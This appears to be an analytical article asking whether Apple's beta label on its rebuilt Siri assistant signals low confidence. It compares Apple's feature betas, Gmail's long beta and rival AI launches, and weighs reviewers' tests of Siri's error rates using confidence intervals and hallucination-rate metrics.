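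In 9to5Mac's view, Apple now considered Siri good enough. The site wrote that Siri had unreliable servers and long waits in 2011, but that many of these problems had disappeared. The Los Angeles Times' *Siri finally exits beta; you could also use Google Voice Search* (2013) said the launch version was sometimes unusable. Apple's *iOS 7 With Completely Redesigned User Interface & Great New Features* (2013) lists new voices, searches of Twitter and Wikipedia, and web results from Bing, but does not describe Siri as more reliable.

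Gene Munster, an analyst at the investment bank Piper Jaffray, independently tested Siri's reliability several times during these years. For the first test, in June 2012, his team asked it 800 questions in a quiet room and 800 on a busy street in Minneapolis. AppleInsider's *Street test measures Siri comprehension at 83%, accuracy at 62%* lists failures such as Siri looking for a person called Elvis Buried when asked "Where is Elvis buried?"

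| Test | Software | Correct answers, as a share of all questions | Munster's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2012, quiet room | iOS 5, beta label | 68% | D |
| December 2012, quiet room | iOS 6, beta label | About 70% | C |
| August 2013 | iOS 6, beta label | 77% | – |
| December 2013 | iOS 7, no label | 79% | C+ |

iOS 6 had hardly changed Siri's accuracy by December 2012, when Siri answered about 70% of all questions correctly, compared with 68% in June. Press reports mixed this measure with a narrower one that counts only the questions Siri understood. MacDailyNews' *Apple’s improved Siri uses Google half as much in iOS 6* (2012) gives the narrower figure for December, 77%, which was already 76% in June. Siri understood 91% of the December questions, and multiplying 77% by 91% gives the 70%.

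The letter grades are even less helpful. *Apple's Siri went to a C+ from C* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2013) reported that Siri got a C in December 2012 and Google Now, Google's assistant at the time, got a D-. But in that month's test, Siri correctly answered 77% of the questions it understood and Google Now 75%. Those scores are too close to explain the difference in grades, so Munster must have been grading something else as well.

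Most of the measured gain in correct answers therefore came between December 2012 and August 2013, when Siri still had the label. The move to iOS 7 added only two points, from 77% to 79%, according to AppleInsider's *Tests find iOS 7 update improves Apple's Siri*. With 800 questions in a test, chance can easily produce a difference that small. But the share of questions Siri understood in noisy places rose from 83% to 94% under iOS 7, which is too large a gain to be chance. MacRumors' *Siri's Accuracy Continues to Improve* also identifies this as the main change.

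Siri became more reliable, but there is no sign that Apple set a target and removed the label when Siri reached it. Siri still failed on about a fifth of Munster's questions three months after the beta ended. The timing better fits the iOS 7 redesign, which changed the look of the whole iPhone, including Siri, and was a convenient moment to drop an old label.

Apple has a better case under its own 2011 definition. It had promised more languages and services, and by 2013 it had added both. Siri launched in English, French and German, gained Japanese in early 2012 and got several more languages with iOS 6 later that year. Computerwoche's *Analyst Gene Munster gives Apple's Siri a grade D for accuracy* lists the services due in the same update, including sports results from Yahoo, restaurant details from OpenTable and film times from Rotten Tomatoes.

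### Apple's other feature betas

Portrait mode was the next well-known case. It used the iPhone 7 Plus's two cameras to keep a person sharp and blur the background. Apple's *Portrait mode now available on iPhone 7 Plus with iOS 10.1* (2016) put "(Beta)" right after the effect's name in a subheading, where it was more prominent than in the press releases that introduced the two versions of Siri. Apple dropped the label with iOS 11, released on September 19, 2017 (*iOS 11 is available tomorrow*, 2017). Apple advertised the feature while it was still a beta, and AppleInsider described it as the centerpiece of the "Shot on iPhone" campaign during that period.

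Universal Control, which lets one keyboard and mouse work across several Macs and iPads, was late, like Siri AI, but left beta quickly. Apple announced it in June 2021, left it out of that October's Mac update, and released it as a beta the following spring, as The Eclectic Light Company's *Inside Universal Control* (2022) recounts. The label lasted from March to May, according to MacRumors' *Universal Control No Longer in Beta in macOS Monterey 12.4* (2022).

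Apple Intelligence is the most recent large case, and the length of its beta is the hardest to determine. Apple said in September 2024 that the first features would arrive in beta the next month, and it released them in October (Apple, 2024). According to the blog Pixel Envy, "beta" appeared in the fine print and in the operating systems but not in the ads, much as with the first Siri. It is unclear when Apple ended this beta. A September 2025 headline in Apple's news archive, "New Apple Intelligence features are available today", omits the word, but so does the headline for Siri AI's release, so the omission doesn't establish that the beta had ended.

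The same archive has a clearer headline from May 2026, when encrypted RCS messaging began rolling out "in beta". RCS is a successor to SMS that both iPhones and Android phones use, and the encryption lets only the sender and recipient read the messages.

| Feature | Beta began | Beta ended | Months | Reason for the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siri | October 2011 | September 2013 | 23 | Apple: more languages and services to come |
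| Portrait mode | October 2016 | September 2017 | 11 | None known |
| Business Chat (messages to companies) | Spring 2018 | Unclear | – | None known |
| iCloud Private Relay (hides a user's web browsing) | September 2021 | Unclear | – | Apple: to get feedback and work with more websites |
| Universal Control | March 2022 | May 2022 | 2 | Press: to get feedback and fix early faults |
| Apple Intelligence | October 2024 | Unclear | – | None known |
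| Encrypted RCS messaging | May 2026 | Unclear | – | None known |

The start date for Business Chat comes from iMore's *iOS 11 review*, and the reason for Universal Control's label comes from iDownloadBlog's *Universal Control loses its beta label*. The table may well be missing smaller features.

Only three of these betas have clear start and end dates. They lasted two, 11 and 23 months. If Siri AI's beta lasted the median 11 months, it would lose the label in August 2027.

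That estimate is very unreliable. Betas that end quickly or with some publicity are easier to date than ones that end quietly, so the three dated betas may be shorter than is typical. If Business Chat, Private Relay and Apple Intelligence each kept the label for more than two years, the median of all six would be more than 23 months.

Even if these three cases were typical, they would be too few to predict much. If Siri AI's beta is a fourth of the same kind, each of the four is equally likely to be the longest, so Siri AI has a one in four chance of keeping its label past August 2028, when its beta would become the longest. It has probably outlasted Universal Control's beta already, which raises the chance to one in three.

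Siri AI's errors are harder to judge than Portrait mode's. When Portrait mode blurs somebody's ear, the photographer can see it, and Apple's engineers can keep working until it seldom happens. A false answer from a language model is harder to notice, and there is no obvious point at which such answers are rare enough to remove the label. But Apple could decide that the label has nothing to do with false answers and drop it once Siri AI supports enough languages, as Apple's 2011 definition of "beta" would allow.

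Apple's release calendar may be a slightly better guide than the median to when Siri's current label will come off. The original Siri and Portrait mode both lost their labels in September, when Apple releases its big annual update, and the next one is due in September 2027. Universal Control is the exception, as it lost its label in an ordinary spring update.

### Google, Amazon and OpenAI

The most famous long beta is Gmail's. Google launched Gmail as a beta on April 1, 2004, and removed the label 63 months later, on July 7, 2009. For the last two of those years, it was selling Gmail to businesses as part of a paid package. Google said it dropped the label because large companies were reluctant to rely on software that sounded like a trial. It also let nostalgic users put "beta" back on the Gmail logo.

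Gmail had improved a great deal by then, but Google's explanation was about how the word "beta" sounded to customers. Google used the label freely in those years, even on products that seemed complete, while Apple rarely used it, according to a 2013 Mashable article reposted in Online Free Magazine's *Apple* (2013). Gmail's five years in beta are therefore a poor guide to how long Apple will keep the label on Siri. They do show that a company can charge for a beta for years, which is relevant now that Apple plans to sell higher usage limits for Siri AI.

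AI companies also use terms other than "beta", with different meanings. Amazon chose "early access" for Alexa+, the version of its assistant rebuilt around large language models. In the United States, early access lasted about ten months, from March 2025 until Amazon opened Alexa+ to everyone there in February 2026. The term describes who can use a product, so it no longer applies once everyone can. Apple's closest equivalent is the Siri AI waitlist, but users who get through it still have a beta. Americans who got Alexa+ after February 2026 had an ordinary product, though not necessarily a more accurate one.

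OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a "research preview". For months, a line at the bottom of the page included that label and a warning that ChatGPT might produce inaccurate information. OpenAI later dropped the label but kept a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Apple, by contrast, has so far put "beta" in Siri AI's settings but said little about errors in its setup instructions.

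OpenAI has also used "preview" for individual models, and those labels tend to be short-lived. It released o1-preview, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024 and replaced it with a newer model, o1, less than three months later. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental" in March 2025 and declared it ready for general use in June. It had also introduced its Bard chatbot as an experiment in 2023, then renamed it Gemini the next year.

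Companies use so many substitutes for "beta" that the absence of the word means little. This weakens the contrast PhoneArena drew in May 2026 between the rebuilt Siri and Google's Gemini Intelligence, which it described as having "No 'beta' badge". PhoneArena did not quote Google's announcement or its small print, so readers can't tell from the article whether Google used a different label or warned about errors.

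The comparison was also uneven because it set a label in Apple's internal test software against a Google product unveiling, where a company has good reason to sound confident.

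## Does the label show that Apple lacks confidence in Siri?

No Apple executive seems to have publicly explained why Siri AI is a beta. Apple gave no reason in its June 8 announcement. Federighi and Mike Rockwell, who leads Siri, talked to reporters that week about the delay and the new design, but neither appears to have discussed the label.

Outsiders therefore have to infer Apple's reasons. Gotechtor, a technology site, interprets the label as "we're not done yet". Siri AI was plainly unfinished, since Apple was still adding languages. But a company can trust what it has built so far even with a year of work left. The claim that Apple lacks confidence is stronger, because it means that Apple's own managers thought Siri AI made too many mistakes to pass as finished.

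### Why Apple held the new Siri back

Apple's managers did lose confidence in an earlier version of the new Siri. In June 2025, Federighi said in Tom's Guide's *Apple WWDC Interview* that Apple had planned two designs, which he called V1 and V2. V1 was working shortly before the June 2024 conference, and Apple announced the features because it had "high confidence" that it could deliver V1 by December, or by spring at the latest. Engineers then spent months trying to make V1 handle more actions inside apps and search better. It never reached the quality Apple wanted, and in the spring of 2025 the company announced the delay and moved to V2.

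*Craig Federighi confirms Apple's first attempt at an AI Siri wasn't good enough* quotes Federighi telling The Wall Street Journal that the team came to feel "this just doesn't work reliably enough to be an Apple product". Greg Joswiak, Apple's marketing chief, said in the same interview that releasing that version would have meant an error rate "that we felt was unacceptable".

Both men also denied that Apple had faked its 2024 demonstration. It showed "real working software, with a real large language model", Federighi said in MacRumors' *Apple Says Personalized Siri Features Shown at WWDC Last Year Were 'Real'* (2025). Working software can still have an unacceptable error rate. In a filmed demonstration, it has to find one flight in one prepared inbox, and the crew can try again if it fails. Once released, it has to work on millions of inboxes that Apple's engineers have never seen.

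Rockwell, who took over Siri in 2025, gave a gentler account in June 2026. In 9to5Mac's *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*, he describes a first version that was "sort of incremental on top of the original Siri". It added tool calling, which lets a language model operate other software, such as a calendar. "We had it working," Rockwell said, but Apple felt it fell short of "the vision and the experience" it wanted. Apple also had a more ambitious design, so it chose that and rebuilt Siri from the ground up. This gave Siri its own app, the ability to work with images as well as text, and the same behavior on every Apple device.

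Rockwell and Federighi were probably describing the same decision. Rockwell attributed it to ambition, while Federighi and Joswiak had talked about errors. Federighi and Joswiak's account is better evidence of what Apple thought in 2025, because they gave it within months of the decision and it embarrassed the company. Rockwell spoke just after the replacement launched, when it suited Apple to describe the old version as only too modest. TechRadar's *‘We tore it to the ground’* questioned whether his explanation was good enough, and suggested that a company with Apple's talent should have known from the start what an AI assistant would require, especially with so many rival models to study.

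Rockwell's account also leaves out the trouble in early 2026. On February 11, Bloomberg's *Apple’s Latest Attempt to Launch New Siri Runs Into Snags* (2026) reported that recent tests had gone badly. Apple had planned to put the new features in iOS 26.4 in March and was now trying to spread them over later versions. According to details quoted by M.G. Siegler, who writes the technology newsletter Spyglass, Siri did not always process queries properly and sometimes took too long. ChannelNews' *Apple’s AI-Powered Siri Upgrade Hits New Delays Ahead of iOS 26.4* adds accuracy problems and a bug that made Siri cut off people who spoke too quickly. Apple told CNBC in response that it still planned to launch in 2026, according to nextpit (2026).

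By then, Apple's engineers were testing the features in internal versions of iOS 26.5, which employees said contained everything Apple had promised in 2024. But MacRumors found none of the new Siri features in the test version of iOS 26.5 that Apple gave developers. Apple seems to have had all the promised features working in some form but been unwilling to show them even to developers.

This is fairly good evidence that Apple had doubts in the winter, although nearly all of it comes from Gurman's anonymous sources. It is weaker evidence that Apple still had doubts in September. Replying slowly and cutting users off are ordinary faults that engineers could fix in seven months. Inaccurate answers are harder to fix, but it is unclear how much of the February software remained in Siri AI.

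The label was already in Apple's internal versions in May. That is consistent with the theory that the February problems had shaken Apple's confidence in Siri, but equally consistent with a routine marking on test software. Complaints from developers and volunteers can't have been Apple's original reason for the label, because none of them had tried Siri AI by then.

### Reasons to think Apple was confident

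In the 2025 interview with Tom's Guide, Federighi promised to announce a date only "when we're ready to seed it", meaning to release it to testers. Apple largely kept to this, since developers could test Siri AI as soon as it was announced. In 2024, by contrast, the public had seen only a video. If Apple had expected the software to embarrass it, it would have had good reason to keep it from thousands of people who would post screenshots of its mistakes.

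Gurman, an early tester, published his verdict on June 14 after using Siri AI for a couple of days on an iPhone, an iPad and a Mac. RedShark News' *Siri AI reaction* summarizes his verdict. Siri moved a calendar appointment that he identified only by the person he was meeting, then renamed it and replaced the dial-in number with a street address. It found restaurant suggestions scattered across his messages and emails, and a TV show that a relative had recommended weeks earlier. It also made a calendar event from an email open in another company's app.

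Gurman judged Siri AI to be about where ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini had been six months before. He compared it to iMovie, Apple's free and simple video editor, and OpenAI's products to Final Cut Pro, Apple's paid editor for professionals. These comparisons describe how much Siri AI can do, but they give little evidence of how often it fails, since the summary lists only tasks that worked. RedShark News also mentions testers who complained of slow results, misunderstood requests and lost conversations. Still, the tasks Gurman tested were much the same as those in the 2024 film, and they worked on his own devices.

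Apple also promoted Siri AI heavily. Bloomberg's *Apple’s AI Reboot Sets Stage for New Devices After Shaky Start* (2026) calls it the centerpiece of that year's operating systems. Apple did the opposite when it lost faith in V1. In 2025 it stopped promoting the improved Siri, as Liedtke reported for the Associated Press in *Apple admits it’s not ready to roll out Siri AI* (2025).

But by 2026 Apple had little choice but to include Siri in its presentation. It had promised the new Siri for two years, and MacRumors reported that it had agreed to pay $250 million to settle the lawsuit over the delay. Leaving Siri out would probably have been worse than showing it perform poorly. Apple had also promoted V1 with "high confidence" in 2024 and given up on it less than a year later, so it could have been wrong about Siri AI too, even if its enthusiasm was sincere.

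The best-known phrase in Apple's announcement, "profoundly more capable", is a more modest claim than it sounds. It compares what Siri AI can do with what the old Siri could do, which is a low standard. In the announcement, Apple promised better accuracy only for dictation ("a major boost") and made no similar claim about Siri's answers.

A simpler explanation for the staged launch is that Apple had only English ready and too few servers for everyone to join at once. *Siri AI launches in English this month, will add five languages* (Mendes, 2026) describes the plan without suggesting that Siri was unreliable. But these limits explain the stages better than they explain the word "beta", because Apple could have announced a finished assistant in English, with other languages to follow and a queue for the first few weeks.

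The language limit may reflect some caution. In MacStories' *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy*, a tester in Italy reports that Siri AI correctly answered a typed request for directions that mixed Italian and English. Language models usually learn many languages in training, so Apple may have been waiting until it had tested the other languages properly, or until the voices and speech recognition were ready.

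Apple does not put a beta label on every AI feature as a matter of course. It labeled Apple Intelligence a beta in 2024, but the new AI photo editing tools in iOS 27 have no such label, even though they belong to the same generation of Apple Intelligence as Siri AI. Apple must have seen some difference between them and Siri. It could be accuracy, or that the photo tools work in any language.

### How much anyone can learn from one word

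Bayes' rule is a formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a person's mind. Here it needs three numbers: the person's estimate, before hearing about the label, of how likely Apple was to have doubts about Siri, how often Apple would use the label if it had doubts, and how often it would use the label if it had none.

Nobody outside Apple knows the real numbers, so the ones in this example are only illustrations. In 200 launches like Siri AI's, Apple has doubts about 100 of the products and is confident in the other 100, so the chance of doubt starts at 50%. Apple puts the beta label on 95 of the products it doubts. If it also labels 80 of the products it trusts, it has doubts about 95 of the 175 labeled products. The label then raises the chance of doubt from 50% to only about 54%.

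Now suppose that Apple labels only 30 of the products it trusts. Then 95 of the 125 labeled products, or 76%, are ones it doubts. The label is now fairly strong evidence that Apple doubts a product, although Apple still labels the same 95 products it doubts.

| Labeled products, out of 100 that Apple trusts | Chance of doubt if there is a label | Chance of doubt if there is no label |
|---|---|---|
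| 95 | 50% | 50% |
| 80 | 54% | 20% |
| 30 | 76% | 7% |
| 5 | 95% | 5% |

The label can seem more informative than it is because its absence would have been informative. With the numbers in the second row, a launch without the label would have cut the chance that Apple doubts Siri AI from 50% to 20%. The label's presence raises that chance much less, because a company that labels nearly everything would probably have used the label either way.

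The result also depends on how likely doubt seemed before the label appeared. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of doubt by the ratio of the two labeling rates, which is 95 to 80 in the second row, or about 1.19. Someone who had followed the delays and already put the chance of doubt at 70% would move to about 73%, so most of their suspicion would come from the delays.

The answer therefore depends almost entirely on how often Apple puts the beta label on products it trusts. It seems to do so often. Apple built an advertising campaign around Portrait mode while the feature was in beta, which would have been odd if it doubted the feature. Apple also has little reason to leave the label off a good product, since the word is easy to miss and gives Apple the excuse that PhoneArena described.

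Other facts point to a lower rate. Apple releases many new features every year and labels only a few of them, and it left even some AI features, the photo tools, unlabeled. The record shows which products had the label, but Apple's opinion of each one is mostly a guess. Apple may have been confident in Portrait mode and nervous about Apple Intelligence, or the other way around. The mixed record makes the first and last rows of the table unlikely, but doesn't help much in choosing between the other two. A rate of 50, for example, would put the chance of doubt at about 66%.

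### Better evidence than the label

Apple's delays are better evidence of its confidence in Siri than the beta label is, because they were expensive. A company might label a feature "beta" even if it were confident in it, but it probably wouldn't postpone its most anticipated feature and risk a lawsuit. The 2025 delay is convincing evidence that Apple distrusted V1.

The same delay is also mildly reassuring about Siri AI. Apple could have released V1 in 2025 with a beta label, as it had Apple Intelligence the year before, but it chose not to. Joswiak said that releasing software with so many errors would have disappointed customers more than waiting. So in 2025, at least, Apple did not think a label was enough to excuse an unreliable Siri. If it applied the same standard in 2026, it must have thought that Siri AI made fewer mistakes than V1. But it may have lowered the standard to keep its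 public promise to deliver by the end of the year.

The limits on what Siri AI can do are the best evidence that Apple still had doubts at launch. Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* points out that Apple's rivals had already moved to agents, programs that carry out long jobs by themselves. Siri AI mostly finds information and performs short actions. In one of Apple's demonstrations, it added camping recommendations from an email to a packing list. When MacStories gave it a slightly longer task, fetching the latest screenshot and then running a shortcut that puts a frame around it, Siri picked the wrong screenshot and could not do the two steps in sequence.

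Federighi told reporters in June that it was "very early days" for long agent tasks, and RedShark News reports that he called such functions "experimental". A year earlier, he had told The Wall Street Journal that no company was automating actions on devices reliably.

His caution makes sense, because errors accumulate over a long task. An assistant that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a five-step task correctly only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). The mistakes can also be harder to undo. A user can check a hotel confirmation number against the email, but can't easily take back a message that Siri has sent to the wrong person.

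Apple's competitors were advertising agents, so Apple gave something up by holding back on them. That makes the restriction better evidence than the label of how much Apple trusts Siri, but only with long tasks. Apple could doubt that Siri can plan a trip and still trust it to find a confirmation number. Privacy and security are also reasons to go slowly. Ray Wang, an analyst at Constellation Research, told Axios that Apple was probably right to put privacy, security and trust first for consumers.

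The option to return to Siri Classic is hardly better evidence than the label that Apple doubts the new Siri. Apple has to maintain the old assistant anyway, for older iPhones and for iPhones in the EU, so offering it to everyone else adds little expense.

Siri AI is off until the user asks for it, which is more interesting than the label because a company with complete faith in the new Siri might have wanted everyone to have it immediately. For now, the waitlist is enough to explain Apple's choice, and it is mainly evidence of a server shortage. If Apple ends the waitlist and still leaves Siri AI off by default, a shortage of servers will be a much less convincing explanation.

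## How often does Siri AI get things wrong?

Nobody outside Apple seems to have measured Siri AI's error rate on a large, fair sample of requests. The evidence comes from journalists and bloggers who tried it on their own devices. Most were impressed, but nearly all also described failures.

In the largest test, the technology writer David Pogue gave the finished version of Siri 125 requests after the September release. Snell (2026), in *David Pogue tests Siri AI*, describes the results as "some surprising successes and a few failures". Snell thinks the failures showed that Siri needs to connect to more apps, including Health. Apple has since begun to fix that particular gap in the November test version of iOS 27.3.

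Pogue chose the requests himself. They ranged from "What's my driver's license number?" to "What are people waiting on me for?", according to his follow-up post, *A Day in the Life of Siri AI* (Pogue, 2026). A driver's license number is either right or wrong, but a list of what people are waiting for could include three real items and miss a fourth, and the scorer has to decide whether that is a pass.

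Pogue's own summary of the result was that Siri is "*so* much better than you think". Snell's "a few failures" is nearer to a score, but it could mean several different numbers. The table shows what some of them would imply. The last column is a 95% confidence interval, the range of true error rates that fit the result reasonably well once luck is taken into account. (The figures use the Wilson method, a standard formula that works well when failures are rare.)

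| Failures out of 125, if "a few" meant | Error rate in the test | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 2% to 9% |
| 10 | 8% | 4% to 14% |
| 20 | 16% | 11% to 23% |

A test of 125 requests can distinguish an assistant that fails 4% of the time from one that fails 16% of the time, but not from one that fails 8% of the time.

The interval accounts only for chance. It is calculated as if the 125 requests were a random sample of everything people ask Siri, which they weren't. Pogue knew what Siri was good at after a summer of practice, so his list could have been too easy. He might also have included hard requests to find Siri's limits, which would make the list harder than ordinary use. Christoffel (2026), in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, recommends the post to people who have got out of the habit of using Siri, and it probably works better as a list of ideas than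 as a test of Siri's accuracy.

A test of this size is also likely to miss rare errors. If Siri did something badly wrong once in every 1,000 requests, a test of 125 requests would have an 88% chance of missing it. Someone who made ten requests a day would still encounter the error about every three months.

Pogue's follow-up lists the 14 requests he made to Siri over one day in late September, from Wednesday dinner to Thursday dinner, along with most of the replies. Two of the requests went wrong. Siri could not find a photo of him with Tim Cook, which Pogue attributed to Cook not being a named person in his photo library. And when he was hungry between two conference sessions and asked for the closest food of any kind, Siri sent him to a vending machine 450 feet away, inside a locked federal building.

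Two failures in 14 requests is 14%, with an interval of 4% to 40%, so we can learn very little about the true rate from the log. Pogue also chose a hectic day to show Siri's potential. The 12 successes are only requests where he noticed nothing wrong. Siri gave him a flight time, a hotel loyalty number and a stranger's old job title from his own data, but the only such answer he mentions checking later is the name of a barbecue restaurant, which Siri had worked out from his photos.

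### Tests before the release

The most detailed early test is Cult of Mac's *I tested the new Siri AI against Apple's claims* (2026). In June, its writer repeated three of Apple's keynote demonstrations on the first developer beta with different questions: one about concert tickets, one about a themed party menu and one about comparing files on a Mac. The article also describes other requests from a week of daily use.

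That makes about 20 requests, of which six went at least partly wrong. In the concert test, the question was where the singer Alice Merton was playing, and Siri replied that she had no upcoming dates in the United States and had last performed in March. That may have been literally true, but her website listed a German festival later in June. ChatGPT got this wrong too. In the menu test, Siri identified the right dessert from an earlier party but dated it to six years ago instead of last month. It also made a shopping list that included ground beef for chili but no beans, tomato sauce or onions.

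The other three failures came from daily use. Siri mistook an arena in Athens, Ohio, for an art museum in Athens, Georgia. It confused two podcasts with similar names. When asked how many computers were in the writer's spreadsheet, which listed 49, it answered "two" and named two that the writer no longer owned.

Six in 20 isn't a fair estimate of Siri's error rate, because the writer chose the most interesting results from a week of use. Errors, such as a wrong museum, were more likely to be included than routine successes, such as a correct alarm. The three demonstrations are a slightly better sample because the writer had committed to them in advance. In nearly all of those tests, Siri did "just as well as Apple's examples".

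Other people who tested it over the summer reached similar verdicts but gave fewer details. Heer (2026), in *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive*, repeated requests from an old Siri demonstration that he had last tried in 2018. The earlier Siri had always stumbled when he asked for a romantic Italian restaurant "near my office", but Siri AI handled it "flawlessly". Techlicious' *Is the new Siri really better* compared the old and new versions on everyday tasks for a couple of weeks. The new one could turn on a 7:30 alarm, list the other alarms around that time, then turn "those" on too. The site called it a clear step up, although "a couple of the headline tricks still fall flat". Wirth (2026), in *We Tried The New Siri Beta*, took the June version as a sign that Siri was finally catching up with Apple's 2024 promises.

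For the gadget magazine Stuff, Grabham gave Siri AI and Google Gemini the same ten questions in June (*I asked Apple's new Siri AI and Google Gemini*, 2026) and did the same with Siri AI and ChatGPT in July (*I asked Apple's new Siri AI and ChatGPT the same 10 questions*, 2026). Ten questions can show differences in style, such as which assistant writes longer answers, but they are much too few to compare accuracy. An assistant that got all ten right could still have a true error rate as high as 28%.

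Tsai (2026) quotes a reviewer who complained in July that Siri's knowledge of the world was "roughly 2-3 weeks stale in some places". This could easily make Siri wrong about a concert or a football league table, though it wouldn't affect a question about Greek mythology. Tsai also quotes the Apple writer Benjamin Mayo, who by August was calling Siri "reliably intelligent", with some bugs and glitches.

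### Reviews of the released version

Professional reviewers mostly liked the September release. Tsai quotes Ivan Mehta of TechCrunch, who for years had used Siri for little besides timers and alarms, but now "repeatedly" gave it complex requests. Federico Viticci of MacStories wrote that what Apple built works "by and large", though results "aren't always perfect". He thought Siri AI was ideal for quick questions, such as an actor's age, but found its models "subpar compared to the competition" for anything harder. Neither reviewer gives an error count in these passages.

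Some users had much more trouble, often with the simplest requests. *Siri is broken* (davep, 2026) describes a blogger's attempts to set timers and reminders from a watch. The old Siri did this almost instantly, but with iOS 27 a reply took close to 20 seconds if the blogger was lucky, and "more often than not" the request failed completely. *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal* (Heer, 2026) calls the new Siri "*really* capable" but says it takes several seconds to pause audio.

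This helps explain why Pogue called Siri AI "a life changer" about a week before davep called it broken. Pogue mostly asked it to find things in his email and notes, which the old Siri could hardly do, while davep mostly wanted timers, which the old Siri did well. An overall error rate would depend heavily on how many requests were for timers.

The most useful account from later in the fall is *Siri Successes and Failures* (podfeet, 2026), by a podcaster who kept notes on both. Siri correctly found the pickup time for an Apple order. It also found an email thanking podfeet for a donation to an app's developer, which podfeet only vaguely remembered making. But on long walks it had become "very hit or miss". It usually created a reminder when asked, but sometimes required podfeet to unlock the iPhone first. It usually sent messages through the Telegram app, but sometimes replied that it couldn't.

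Nearly all the tests above could miss these intermittent failures, because most testers seem to have tried each request once. A request that works four times in five will usually pass on a single try. In November, Persaud (2026) complained of the same inconsistency in *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI*, and wrote that Siri was better than before but still clearly in a testing phase.

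The complaints changed between June and the fall. Cult of Mac's writer had mainly caught Siri giving wrong answers, whereas davep, Heer and podfeet mainly wrote about slow replies and refusals. Apple may have made false answers rarer over the summer, but the reviewers have different habits, and slow replies are much easier to notice than false ones. Testing the current version on the spreadsheet and the photo from Athens would give better evidence than any comparison between reviewers.

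### Four kinds of error

The failures in these accounts fall into roughly four kinds.

| Kind of error | Example | Source | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | Siri takes an arena in Ohio for a museum in Georgia | Cult of Mac | First developer beta |
| Wrong item from personal data | It finds two computers in a spreadsheet of 49 | Cult of Mac | First developer beta |
| Wrong action | Selecting an old Siri conversation opens another app's settings | podfeet | Released |
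| Failure to answer or act | It sometimes refuses to send a Telegram message | podfeet | Released |

Some cases are hard to classify. The vending machine was 450 feet away, so Siri's answer was true but useless to a hungry man outside a locked door. Siri started the chili list correctly but didn't finish it.

The settings problem was almost certainly an ordinary bug. Another user reproduced it, podfeet reported it to Apple, and it was gone in macOS 27.2. If the spreadsheet error came from the language model rather than a bug, it may be harder to fix permanently.

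A refusal is usually the least harmful of the four, because the user knows about it at once and can send the message by hand. It can still be the most irritating. Podfeet was on a walk, with the phone in a pocket, and wanted to avoid sending the message by hand.

### Errors about a person's own data

People can often catch a false statement about the world. They may know something about the subject, or a friend may correct them, and a web search will usually show whether the statement is true. If Siri gets a famous person's birthday wrong, thousands of people might ask the same question, and one of them will post a screenshot of the mistake.

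None of this helps much when someone asks Siri for a forgotten hotel confirmation number, because nobody else has asked for that number. Cult of Mac's writer noticed the spreadsheet error because Siri's answer, "two", was obviously wrong for a collector with 49 computers. If Siri had answered "46", the writer might well have believed it.

However, a user who thinks to check a personal answer can compare it with the original in a few seconds if Siri identifies the source. Cult of Mac found that Siri cited its sources every time without being asked. When podfeet asked about the donation, Siri named the sender and date of the email. It also mentioned a reminder to donate that was marked complete four days after the thank-you note, probably because podfeet ticked it off late.

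People are less likely to check an answer that Siri speaks. Pogue asked his watch for his flight time while wrapping a power cord, so he had no hand free to open anything. Checking the sources also won't show people what Siri left out. If the answer to "What are people waiting on me for?" omits a colleague's request, every email it cites will be genuine, and the user can find the missing one only by reading through the inbox.

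### The models and Apple's own figures

Siri mainly uses AFM 3 Cloud, one of the five models behind Apple Intelligence, according to Andrew Cunningham's review of macOS 27, which Tsai quotes. ChatGPT is still available as an optional extension, so a wrong answer from ChatGPT inside Siri is not evidence about Apple's model.

Apple does not appear to have published an error rate for Siri AI. The closest thing is a leaked figure for the version it abandoned. Willison (2025), in *Apple's Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes*, quotes Gurman's account of an internal meeting where Apple executive Walker explained the delay. Apple had found that the technology worked properly only "two-thirds to 80% of the time", and Walker wanted to improve it until users "can really count on" it.

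This puts the "unacceptable" error rate that Joswiak mentioned a few months later at roughly a fifth to a third of attempts with the old design. The first Siri was still failing on about a fifth of Gene Munster's questions after Apple dropped its beta label in 2013. The two figures come from different tests, and finding a flight in someone's email is harder than most of what Munster asked. Still, the failure rate that Apple considered too high for release in 2025 seems to have been close to the one it tolerated in a finished product in 2013.

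If Apple kept to that standard, Siri AI should fail on fewer than a fifth of the requests in Apple's tests. Pogue's results are compatible with that failure rate, but he used different requests, and Apple has not said what rate it was aiming for.

### Hallucination rates

AI companies and testing firms often publish a model's "hallucination rate", a figure that is easy to misread. One widely used version comes from AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. It has thousands of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A model has to answer without searching the web, but it may reply that it doesn't know.

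The hallucination rate in this test is not the share of all answers that are false. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model failed to answer correctly, whether it gave a wrong answer or declined. It measures how often a model guesses when it should have admitted that it didn't know. Two invented models show the difference:

| Out of 100 questions | Model A | Model B |
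|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90 | 40 |
| Wrong | 8 | 12 |
| "I don't know" | 2 | 48 |
| Hallucination rate | 8 ÷ 10 = 80% | 12 ÷ 60 = 20% |

Model A has four times the hallucination rate of Model B but gives fewer false answers, because it answers far more questions correctly. Model B is more likely to say so when it doesn't have the answer. Someone choosing an assistant would want to see both the hallucination rate and the share of correct answers.

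Siri AI does not appear to have a score on this test. Getting one would be awkward because the assistant is built into Apple's devices, so a tester would have to ask it thousands of questions there, and Apple plans to limit daily use.

Gemini does have scores, but they are not a reliable guide to Siri AI, even though Google's technology went into Apple's models. Google offers several Gemini models with different scores, and Apple did its own training afterwards. That later training strongly affects how often a model answers "I don't know", so two models with similar knowledge can have very different hallucination rates.

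Even an AA-Omniscience score for AFM 3 Cloud itself would cover only part of what Siri does. Models can't look things up during the test, but Siri answers many questions that way. The test also doesn't cover questions about a user's own mail or photos, or tasks in apps. If Pogue was right about why Siri missed the Tim Cook photo, the fault was in his photo library's labels, and a model with a perfect memory for facts would have missed it too. Under the test's rules, "I couldn't find any photos" would probably count as "I don't know", which would lower Siri's hallucination rate even though Siri had failed to find the photo.

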